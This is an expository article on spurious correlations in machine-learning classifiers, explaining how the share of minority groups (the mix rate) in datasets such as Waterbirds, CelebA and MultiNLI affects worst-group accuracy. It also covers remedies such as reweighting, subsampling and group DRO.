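# Estimating the share of minority groups in unlabelled data, and its effect on worst-group robustness

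## What is a minority group's share, and who needs to know it?

An image classifier can lower its error on labelled training examples by using any feature that tends to accompany the label, including features unrelated to what the label means. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that based its predictions on markers specific to each hospital. The markers helped predict pneumonia because it was more common at some hospitals than at others. A feature that accompanies a class in the training data but does not define it is called a *spurious attribute*.

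A classifier that relies on a spurious attribute can score well on average and still fail on the minority of examples where the attribute points to the wrong class. Several methods for preventing this failure and some tests for it depend on the minority's size, which is often unknown because measuring it would require labelling the attribute in each image.

### The four groups of Waterbirds

The usual example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing dataset and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. Bird type is the class, and background is the spurious attribute.

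A *group* consists of all examples that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute, so two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. A *group label* is an annotation that identifies an example's group. In the training data Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of each bird type on the matching background, which gives the following counts, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list them (the percentages follow from the counts):

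| Group | Training images | Share of its class | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 95.0% | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 95.0% | 22.0% |

Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are *aligned* examples, in which the background matches the class. The other 240 images are *conflicting*. A group's *within-class share* is the fraction of its class that the group makes up. Landbirds on water are 184 of 3,682 landbirds (5.00%), and waterbirds on land are 56 of 1,113 waterbirds (5.03%). The *mix rate* is the fraction of the whole dataset that is conflicting, which is 240 of 4,795 images (5.01%).

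A group's share of its class is easy to confuse with its share of the dataset. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of waterbirds but only 1.2% of the images, and papers quote both figures; *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), for example, gives 1.2%. Some papers also swap the classes when they report the counts. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) both list 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water. *ExMap* (2024) assigns the counts as in the table above, and the original paper gives 56 as the number of waterbirds on land. The swap leaves the within-class shares at 5% but wrongly makes waterbirds the more common class.

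The standard measure of the failure is *worst-group accuracy*, a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. For a classifier $f$ with input $x$, class $y$ and groups $g$,

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\; \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid g\right].$$

*Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), fits a model to minimise its average loss, ignoring groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way on Waterbirds, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including those from small groups, so the accuracy gap appeared only on new images.

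Larger pretrained models have not solved the problem. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a large image-and-text model, without changing CLIP's weights. On a benchmark of car pictures with two spurious attributes, the classifier scored 81.2% overall but 38.7% on the worst group.

### One mix rate, many pairs of shares

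Let $\pi_y$ be the fraction of the dataset that belongs to class $y$, and $s_y$ the conflicting share within that class. The mix rate $r$ is then a weighted sum:

$$r = \sum_y \pi_y\, s_y .$$

For Waterbirds this is 0.768 × 0.0500 + 0.232 × 0.0503, which is 0.0501. The mix rate nearly equals each within-class share only because Sagawa and colleagues used the same 95/5 split for both bird types. Real data come with no such guarantee. Take three invented datasets, each with 800 landbirds and 200 waterbirds:

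| Dataset | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Mix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (5% of landbirds) | 10 (5% of waterbirds) | 5% |
| B | 10 (1.25%) | 40 (20%) | 5% |
| C | 50 (6.25%) | 0 (0%) | 5% |

Someone who knows only the 5% cannot tell these cases apart, although they need different treatment. C has no waterbirds on land, so no weighting of the examples can give that group any influence on training.

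The mix rate does give an upper bound on the conflicting share in each class. Since no term in the sum is negative, $s_y \le r/\pi_y$, so in all three datasets the conflicting share is at most 6.25% among landbirds and at most 25% among waterbirds. The bound is fairly tight for the common class but loose for the rare class, which unfortunately contains the smallest group in Waterbirds.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, define the mix rate more generally, as how often candidate concepts such as bird type and background disagree. They also define a separate rate for each conflicting group, $\pi_y s_y$ in the notation above. Their method, ACE, divides an assumed mix rate evenly between the conflicting groups by default. The true division on Waterbirds-like data is closer to three to one, and for such datasets they switched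 to a variant without the even split.

The mix rate has other names. Mertia and colleagues call it the "bias-ratio". *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) uses its complement, the *spurious ratio*, so a spurious ratio of 0.95 is a mix rate of 5%. When the labelled data contain no conflicting examples, their mix rate is zero and the correlation is called *complete*.

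### Two meanings of "unlabelled"

Papers on this subject use "unlabelled" in two senses. In the first, every example has a class label but no group label. For example, a dataset may record that a picture shows a waterbird but not what the background is. Liu and colleagues' training data are like this, and *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) uses the term "group-unlabeled" for such data. In the second sense, examples have neither kind of label, as in Daniels and colleagues' target data.

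Class labels reduce the number of quantities to estimate. With them, the class proportions $\pi_y$ come from counting, and a problem like Waterbirds has two unknowns, the conflicting share in each class. Without class labels, the shares of all four groups are unknown, but they sum to one, so only three need to be estimated.

Some methods accept data with or without class labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) infers group labels by comparing the training set with a second dataset whose groups are mixed in different proportions. If the second dataset has no class labels, the method instead uses features that a network has extracted from the images.

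### Training, target and test data

Any statement about the mix rate must specify the dataset, because the training, target and test data can each have a different one. *Target data* are unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be used.

Waterbirds is an example. Its mix rate is 5% in the training images but 50% in the test images and in the validation images, which researchers use to choose a model's settings. Sagawa and colleagues divided each bird type evenly between land and water in those two sets so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. They acknowledged that a validation set in practice would more likely be as skewed as the training set. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) point out in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that a method that trains on the validation images can improve without explicitly balancing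 the groups, because the even split has already balanced them.

The datasets differ more in experiments on complete correlation. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) pairs labelled data that contain no conflicting examples with unlabelled target data that contain some. Daniels and colleagues used the same setup and varied the target mix rate from 10% to 100%.

Class proportions can also change, as *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) notes of Waterbirds, and this alone changes the mix rate, by the formula above. Suppose the within-class shares of birds on the wrong background in the invented dataset B stay at 1.25% and 20%, but the target data contain as many waterbirds as landbirds. The mix rate then rises from 5% to 10.6%.

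### What the share is for

The most direct use of a group's share is to decide how much each training example counts. *Reweighting* multiplies an example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the dataset, so that every group has the same total weight. A waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86 (4,795 divided by 56) and a landbird on land about 1.4. Sagawa and colleagues instead sampled from each group with equal probability, which has the same effect in expectation. A cruder option is to cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which on Waterbirds keeps 224 images out of 4,795. Errors in an assumed share lead to errors in the weights, so someone who believes a group is twice as large as it is will give it half the weight it should have.

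*Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, gives up on the average and minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g(\theta)$ for its average loss over the $n_g$ training examples in group $g$. During training the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight towards groups with high loss, so nobody has to set the weights from the share. Group size comes back in a refinement that adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with $C$ a constant to tune, on the grounds that models overfit small groups more. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. In a broader comparison with tuned settings, ordinary training reached 63.7% on the worst group, reweighting 88.0% and group DRO 91.4%, while average accuracy slipped from 97.0% to 95.1% and 93.5%.

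Both methods need a group label on every training example, so knowing the minority group's share is not enough. A practitioner can use the share to work out how heavy a weight should be, but needs group labels, or guesses at them, to decide which images get that weight.

Because such labels are expensive, many researchers try to use fewer of them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation, or nowhere. Methods that use them only in validation can still depend heavily on them. Liu and colleagues' method, JTT, trains a model once, then trains again with extra weight on the examples it got wrong, using no group labels on the training set. It reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, but 62.5% when they chose them by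 average accuracy.

Recent results without group labels are closer to those of methods that use them. *SAGE* (2026) lists 88.7% on Waterbirds for DISC, which it classes as using no group labels, and 89.9% for group DRO. Han and Zou, however, count DISC among the methods that need other information related to the groups, such as human inspection.

A share can also be a parameter of a method. CVaR DRO (named after conditional value at risk) works without group labels by minimising the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss. The reasoning is that if α is close to the smallest group's share of the dataset, this average is an upper bound on the worst group's loss, whichever group that is. Liu and colleagues tried setting α to the smallest group's share on a benchmark of celebrity faces, and it came out best in tuning. On Waterbirds they tried only 0.1, 0.2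 and 0.5, and chose 0.2, far above the smallest group's share of 0.012, so their experiment doesn't show whether the true share would have done better there. ACE also has a parameter of this kind, an assumed lower bound on the target mix rate.

Finally, average test accuracy depends on the share, because it is the sum of the groups' accuracies weighted by their shares. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues report that a classifier trained in the ordinary way is correct on 99.3% of landbirds on land, 73.3% of landbirds on water, 72.6% of waterbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water. Weighted by the training proportions, these accuracies average 97.3%. With the same class proportions but a mix rate of 50%, the same classifier averages 85.9%. For this reason, Sagawa and colleagues weight their average test accuracies by the training proportions, even though their test images are split evenly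 between backgrounds.

The groups' shares do not change worst-group accuracy in this way, but they do affect how precisely it can be measured. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, 133 of them waterbirds on land. If it were as skewed as the training set, it would have about 14. At a true accuracy of 72.6%, the standard error of the measurement is about 4 percentage points with 133 images and about 12 with 14, which is easily large enough to lead to choosing the wrong model. Delzer and Bender kept the skew in their validation data to imitate medical and other safety-critical uses, and found that having so few minority examples made the choice of models and settings unreliable.

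## How does imbalance within a class harm the smaller group?

In some datasets, the classifier with the highest possible average accuracy misclassifies every conflicting example. This happens when the spurious attribute predicts the class more reliably than anything the classifier can detect about the object itself.

### An example with two cues

Suppose that half the birds in a dataset are waterbirds and half are landbirds, and that a classifier has two cues for each bird. The true cue, say the shape of the body, indicates the right class 90% of the time. The background indicates the right class in a fraction 1 − *r* of cases, where *r* is the mix rate and is the same for both bird types. Within each class, the two cues err independently. Let *c* stand for the true cue and *a* for the background, each +1 if it points to a waterbird and −1 if it points to a landbird. By Bayes' rule,

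$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{waterbird}\mid c,a)}{\Pr(\text{landbird}\mid c,a)} = c\,\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} + a\,\log\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

The best average predictor predicts "waterbird" when this sum is positive. If the cues point to different classes, the prediction follows the one with the larger weight. The true cue's weight is log 9, or about 2.20, at any mix rate.

| Mix rate | Weight of background | Average accuracy | Accuracy on aligned examples | Accuracy on conflicting examples |
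|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 2.94 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| 9% | 2.31 | 91% | 100% | 0% |
| 11% | 2.09 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

As the mix rate rises from 9% to 11%, worst-group accuracy jumps from 0% to 90%, while average accuracy barely changes. The threshold is 10% because the true cue is wrong 10% of the time. If the cue were wrong only 1% of the time, the threshold would be 1%. Whether a 5% minority is large enough to avoid this failure therefore depends on the true cue's error rate.

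Reweighting works in this example by raising the effective mix rate. At a true mix rate of 5%, full balance requires giving each conflicting example 19 times the weight of an aligned one, but any factor above 19/9, or about 2.1, moves the predictor past the threshold. A rough estimate of the share would therefore be enough here. Real classifiers have no such sharp threshold, so they may need a more accurate estimate.

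*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss. The trade-off implies that relying on the feature can improve predictions as long as the test data resemble the training data.

### Class imbalance and attribute imbalance

The example has equal classes and equal conflicting shares, and real datasets often have neither. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the possible imbalances by splitting a classifier's prediction into three factors:

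$$\Pr(y\mid x)=\frac{\Pr(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{\Pr(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{\Pr(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{\Pr(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\Pr(y),$$

where $x_{\text{core}}$ stands for the features that define the class. The attribute enters through the middle factor and the class frequencies through the last. They distinguish four basic problems, illustrated here with 1,000 invented birds each:

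| Problem | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| Attribute imbalance | 475 | 25 | 475 | 25 |
| Class imbalance | 475 | 475 | 25 | 25 |
| Attribute generalisation (a value missing from training) | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Under both spurious correlation and attribute imbalance, 5% of each bird type is on the rarer background. Under attribute imbalance, the rarer background is water for both types, so the background carries no information about the class and its weight in the two-cue formula is log 1, or zero. The best predictor does not use it and gets 90% of every group right. Imbalance within a class misleads this predictor only if the background proportions differ between the classes. Attribute imbalance can still hurt a real classifier, which has few pictures of birds on water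 to learn from.

Class imbalance adds another term to the log odds. Yang and colleagues list Waterbirds as having spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance. Suppose the two-cue predictor uses the Waterbirds training counts. Among birds on water whose true cue points to a landbird, the expected counts are about 166 landbirds and 106 waterbirds, so the predictor follows the true cue and gets 90% of landbirds on water right. Among birds on land whose true cue points to a waterbird, the expected counts are about 50 waterbirds and 350 landbirds, so it gets every waterbird on land wrong. Each group makes up 5% of its class, but landbirds on water benefit from belonging to the more common class. If the classes are weighted equally, they lose that benefit and the predictor gets every bird in both groups wrong.

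Real networks are less lopsided. The ordinary classifier described in the previous section got about 73% of each group right.

### Simple cues and memorised examples

Neural networks can come to rely on the background even when the true cue never errs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this in a linear model. Each input consists of two numbers, $\beta_c y$ and $\beta_s a$, where the class *y* and the attribute *a* are each +1 or −1, and the βs measure how strongly each feature shows in the input. The attribute matches the class with probability α, which is one minus the mix rate. The first number alone is enough to classify everything correctly. If training starts from zero, though, the first step changes the two weights in proportion to $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$, so the attribute takes the lead whenever

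$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c .$$

The attribute needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the true feature at a mix rate of 5%, and twice as strong at 25%.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a result of this kind for a two-layer neural network. In their problem, the class depends on whether two of the input's *d* binary entries differ, which no linear function can compute. A third entry, the shortcut, matches the class except in a fraction λ of examples. During training, the network's weights on the shortcut grow exponentially fast. The network soon classifies aligned examples by a wide margin, so they contribute little further to learning, and learning of the true rule stays suppressed. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows, accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even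 with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule without the shortcut.

The theorem doesn't cover a constant share such as 5%, but they give preliminary evidence that in this case the network eventually learns the true rule in a separate set of neurons, while retaining the shortcut. This would fit the finding in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that retraining only a network's last layer on held-out data greatly improves its results, because the useful features are already present but the last layer weights them wrongly.

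A network with enough parameters can also reach zero training error by following the attribute and *memorising* the exceptions, fitting each conflicting example through details that do not recur in other images. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* demonstrates this with a linear classifier that has one spurious feature, one true feature and 1,200 noise features. With ordinary training, the classifier used the spurious feature for the aligned examples and the noise for the conflicting ones. Its predictions for conflicting examples were correct only in small regions around the memorised points, and new conflicting examples fell outside those regions. This explains how a network can classify every training image in Waterbirds correctly and still fail on new images from the small groups.

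*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows that when conflicting examples are scarce, a maximum-margin classifier (one that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points) relies more on the spurious feature. It is then confidently wrong over a large region, so choosing images to label by the classifier's uncertainty tends to miss the conflicting ones.

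### Do larger models make it worse?

Evidence from 2020 suggested that larger models can have higher worst-group error. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size with group reweighting. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which the class is blond or not blond and the spurious attribute is gender, they varied the width of an image network from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, and networks wide enough to fit the training data perfectly had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on up to 10,000 random features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, while models that fitted the training data perfectly had errors of at least 42.4%. Average error improved with size on both datasets.

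Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples. With 1,000 birds from the two-cue example and a mix rate of 5%, a model that follows the background has to memorise 50 exceptions, while one that follows the true cue has to memorise about 100. Following the background requires less memorisation whenever the mix rate is below 10%, the same threshold as before. In a linear version of the problem, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the squared norm of the model's weights grows with the number of conflicting examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it uses the true one. Reweighting the examples does not help an unregularised linear model that can fit all its training data, because training converges to the same maximum-margin classifier however the examples are weighted.

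Later results are more favourable to large models. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that under ordinary training, worst-group error generally fell or stayed level as models grew. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words accompany contradictions. In the 2020 result, larger size did harm under reweighting, and models trained in the ordinary way did badly at every size, so the two results don't directly conflict.

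LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With suitable class balancing, increasing model size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted the training data perfectly and by up to 40 points among those that did not. Without class balancing, or with an unsuitable method of it, larger models did no better or did worse. The 2020 finding therefore does not hold as a general rule for pretrained models.

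In one case, imbalance even helps. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers is odd or even, with the parity of the largest integer as the shortcut. They counted a run as successful if the model got all 2,048 conflicting test examples right. Two-layer models with two attention heads succeeded in none of 30 runs at a mix rate of 50%, but in 43% of runs at 30% and 77% at 10%. For one-layer models with a single head, success fell from 33% to 7% to 0% over the same mix rates.

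Chou and Hoang suggest that once a model has learned the shortcut, examples that fit it produce almost no gradient, so the conflicting examples dominate further learning. Their evidence is correlational. Their task also differs from most image problems because it has an exact rule and the models train for 15,000 passes through the data. Still, their result shows that a smaller minority group does not always fare worse.

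### When balancing the data is enough

The simplest remedies equalise the classes or the groups. They do this either by reweighting or by *subsampling*, which discards examples from the larger classes or groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* compares them on four benchmarks, including CivilComments, a set of online comments in which the class is toxic or not toxic and the attribute is whether the comment mentions an identity such as a religion. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent:

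| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

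Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. According to the paper, group subsampling does worse on MultiNLI because negation words appear in only a small part of the dataset, so full balancing discards a lot of data to remove a mild correlation.

Class reweighting recovers about half of the average gain from group reweighting without using group labels in training. However, all these figures depend on group labels in the validation data. When the experimenters chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, the mean for each of these methods fell by 10 to 24 points.

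Class balancing works best when the rare group belongs to the rare class and the common class is evenly split between groups. In CelebA, blond men are 5.7% of blond people, while the much larger non-blond class is about half women and half men. Subsampling the classes in CelebA therefore removes only non-blond people. On Waterbirds it removes landbirds, including most of the landbirds on water, and LaBonte and colleagues found that this lowered worst-group accuracy.

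They also found that with class reweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed over long training runs until it was no better than without balancing. They think the models overfitted the smallest group. Reweighting CelebA by class makes each picture of a blond man count almost six times as much, but adds no new ones. Their runs on CelebA were about three times the usual length and did not stop early. Stopping at a well-chosen point appears to prevent the collapse, which probably explains why class reweighting does well in the table above. Choosing that point usually requires group labels, although in their tests worst-class accuracy often led to the same choice of balancing method. They also propose discarding part of the larger class and reweighting the remaining data, which beat either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

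Neither remedy helps with every kind of imbalance. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets and grouped the datasets by their main problem. Balancing the data used to train the final classifier, with the features held fixed, raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but did not raise it under attribute imbalance. Balancing the data used to learn the features raised it by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance. Neither approach helped when an attribute value was missing from the training data. Most of these datasets combine several problems, so the averages are only a rough guide to the effect on any one problem.

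### Share and absolute number

A group's share and its number of examples usually change together, and few experiments vary one while holding the other fixed. In the 2020 simulations of model size, for example, the training set always had 3,000 examples. Raising the aligned fraction from 50% to 90% made large models perform worse on the small groups, but it also cut the number of conflicting examples from 1,500 to 300.

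In the two-cue example, the harm to the smaller group depends only on the share of conflicting examples. Doubling a dataset at a mix rate of 5% doubles the number of conflicting examples, but the best average predictor still gets all of them wrong. If this is the cause of the problem, more data at the same mix rate will not fix it.

Group subsampling raises the smallest group's share without changing its size, so it can test the effect of imbalance on real data. On CelebA, it kept all 1,387 blond men in the training set and raised them from 5.7% to 50% of the blond people. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model trained on this subset, 3.4% of the original data, had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with over 60% for large models trained on the full data with reweighting. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a similar benefit for maximum-margin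 classifiers when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

Class subsampling on Waterbirds does roughly the reverse, cutting the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56 but leaving them at 5% of landbirds. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the resulting harm to the group's smaller proportion, and its share of the whole dataset does fall from 3.8% to 2.5%. But class reweighting lowers the group's effective share by the same amount while keeping all 184 images, and it scores 86.1% in the table above, against 82.4% for class subsampling. The loss of images is therefore the more likely cause. Correcting the weights with an accurate estimate of the group's share cannot make up for having very few examples.

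### Varying the share in vision-language models

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the share of conflicting examples while fine-tuning large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They built a benchmark, SpuriVerse, from questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. Human reviewers confirmed that a misleading feature probably caused each error. For example, an umbrella in a sunny scene led the model to answer "rainy". The benchmark covers 124 misleading correlations of this kind, each with one original image and ten generated ones. All these images are conflicting examples, although the paper calls them "spurious".

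For the experiment, they set aside 80% of the correlations for training and validation. They kept the generated images for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of these correlations and replaced the rest with the same number of ordinary questions. They then tested the models on correlations that had not appeared in training. As the fraction rose, both models they fine-tuned did better on the unseen conflicting examples and worse on ordinary questions. A related set of runs shows the size of the effect, as accuracy in per cent:

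| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, conflicting | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, conflicting | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Both kinds | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |
| Generated conflicting examples | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |

Fine-tuning only on conflicting examples lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 16.6 points for Llama and 14.0 for Qwen. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions lowered it by only about 2 points and 1 point, respectively, so most of the loss came from the choice of data. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' accuracy on ordinary questions may depend partly on shortcuts.

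The two-cue formula suggests another explanation, because it gives the background a negative weight at mix rates above 50%. Above 90%, the best predictor always gives the opposite answer to the one the background suggests. Training only on conflicting examples may therefore teach a model to go against the misleading feature instead of ignoring it, which would also produce errors on ordinary images. The share of generated images rises along with the share of conflicting examples, which further complicates the interpretation. With both kinds of data, the models lost only about half as much on ordinary questions and kept more than two thirds of the gain on conflicting ones.

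## Which benchmarks contain spurious correlations, and what are their mix rates?

Researchers test methods for countering spurious correlations on a fairly small set of datasets, including Waterbirds. Mix rates in the training data range from zero to over 40%, but a high mix rate does not make a benchmark easy. Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups for the first three benchmarks in the table below. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, and *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) describes the last four.

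| Benchmark | Class | Spurious attribute | Rare groups in training | Conflicting share in training | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Waterbirds on land (56) | 5% of each class | Rebalanced to 50% of each class |
| CelebA | Blond or not blond | Gender | Blond men (1,387) | 5.7% of blond people, about half of the rest | Official split, not rebalanced |
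| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation words | Entailments with negation (1,521) | About 2% of entailments | Random split, so the same mix |
| Colored MNIST | Digit, 0 to 9 | Colour | Digits in another digit's colour | 0.5%, 1% or 5% overall | 90% |
| BFFHQ (faces) | Young or old | Gender | Young men, old women | 0.5% overall | One set at 50%, one at 100% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not toxic | Identity group mentioned | – | – | – |
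| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | – | – | – |
| NICO++ | Many kinds of object, plant and animal | One of six settings, such as grass or rock | – | – | – |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Finding or no finding | Race and gender | – | – | – |

Bell and colleagues chart only the smallest, largest and average group sizes for the last four benchmarks, which is not enough to work out the shares within each class. The 2% for MultiNLI is based on the assumption that its three classes are equally large.

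The test sets differ because only some experimenters could make more conflicting examples. Sagawa and colleagues were able to rebalance the Waterbirds test set because they composed the images themselves. For MultiNLI, they combined the published training and development data and split it at random into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. They did this because the official test labels are withheld for an online leaderboard, and the usual split would have left too few rare examples to measure performance on them.

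The Colored MNIST test set has a mix rate of 90%, which is what chance would produce, because a randomly coloured digit has another digit's colour nine times out of ten when there are ten colours. With two backgrounds, chance would produce a mix rate of 50%. Han and colleagues also use Multi-bias MNIST, in which seven attributes each match the digit with a set probability. If each attribute independently conflicts with the digit in 10% of images, 52% of images contain at least one conflicting attribute, so a 10% mix rate here is not comparable to a 10% mix rate in a benchmark with one misleading cue.

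### CelebA: imbalance in one class

CelebA's gender imbalance is confined to the blond class. The training set has 1,387 blond men, who make up 5.7% of its blond people. This implies that roughly 24,300 of the 162,770 training images, or 15%, show blond people.

In CelebA, blond hair is correlated with being a woman, so the conflicting groups are blond men and women who are not blond. About half of the people who are not blond are women, roughly 69,000, which puts the mix rate above 40%. By this measure CelebA is nearly balanced, but a network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on it in the standard way scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. They got 60.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds, which has a mix rate of 5%.

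The two-cue calculation from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier has a cue to hair colour that is right 90% of the time, which moves the log odds of "blond" up or down by 2.20. The rarity of blond hair contributes −1.74. Being a woman contributes log(0.943/0.5), or +0.63, and being a man contributes log(0.057/0.5), or −2.17. When the hair cue points to blond, the total is +1.09 for a woman and −1.71 for a man. The predictor with the best average accuracy therefore labels every man non-blond, so it gets all the non-blond men right and all the blond men wrong. It gets 90% of women right whatever their hair colour, and its average accuracy is 93.5%. Without the gender term, the total would be +0.46 when the hair cue points to blond, and the predictor would get 90% of blond men right.

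So only one of the two conflicting groups, blond men, suffers. It makes up 0.85% of the training images, which is a tiny part of the mix rate. An error of one percentage point in an estimate of CelebA's mix rate is larger than this whole group, so the useful quantity here is the share of men among blond people.

Group DRO can still help when the attribute is somewhat wrong. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four unrelated attributes, such as eyeglasses, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with similarly strong regularisation.

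On MultiNLI, knowing the exact group shares did not lead to good weights. When Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by the inverse of their true shares, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training and well below the 77.7% of group DRO. They suggest that the weighting overemphasised the rare group, so the model fitted that group's training examples extremely well at the expense of the other groups.

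### Complete-correlation versions

*Diversify and Disambiguate* introduced versions of these benchmarks, with the suffix "-CC", whose labelled data have a mix rate of zero. The labelled data contain only the majority groups, and the original validation set, without its labels, serves as target data. Waterbirds-CC drops the 240 conflicting training images and keeps 4,555. A classifier that uses only the background can then fit the labelled data perfectly, so those data give no reason to prefer one that uses the bird.

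Weighting methods can't help here because the training data has no minority examples to weight. On Waterbirds-CC, worst-group accuracy was 7.0% with ordinary training and 47.1% with group DRO, compared with 50% for guessing. On MultiNLI-CC, it was 22.8% and 39.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The paper's own method, DivDis, trains two classifiers to disagree on the target data, then uses 16 labelled target examples to choose between them. It reached 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC and 71.5% on MultiNLI-CC.

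The name CelebA-CC refers to several datasets. *Diversify and Disambiguate* introduced four, none of which pairs hair colour with gender. In one, the class is whether the mouth is slightly open and the spurious attribute is lipstick. Daniels and colleagues used hair colour and gender, so their labelled data contain only blond women and dark-haired men. They also changed MultiNLI-CC by merging "entailment" and "neutral" into one class. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable on either benchmark.

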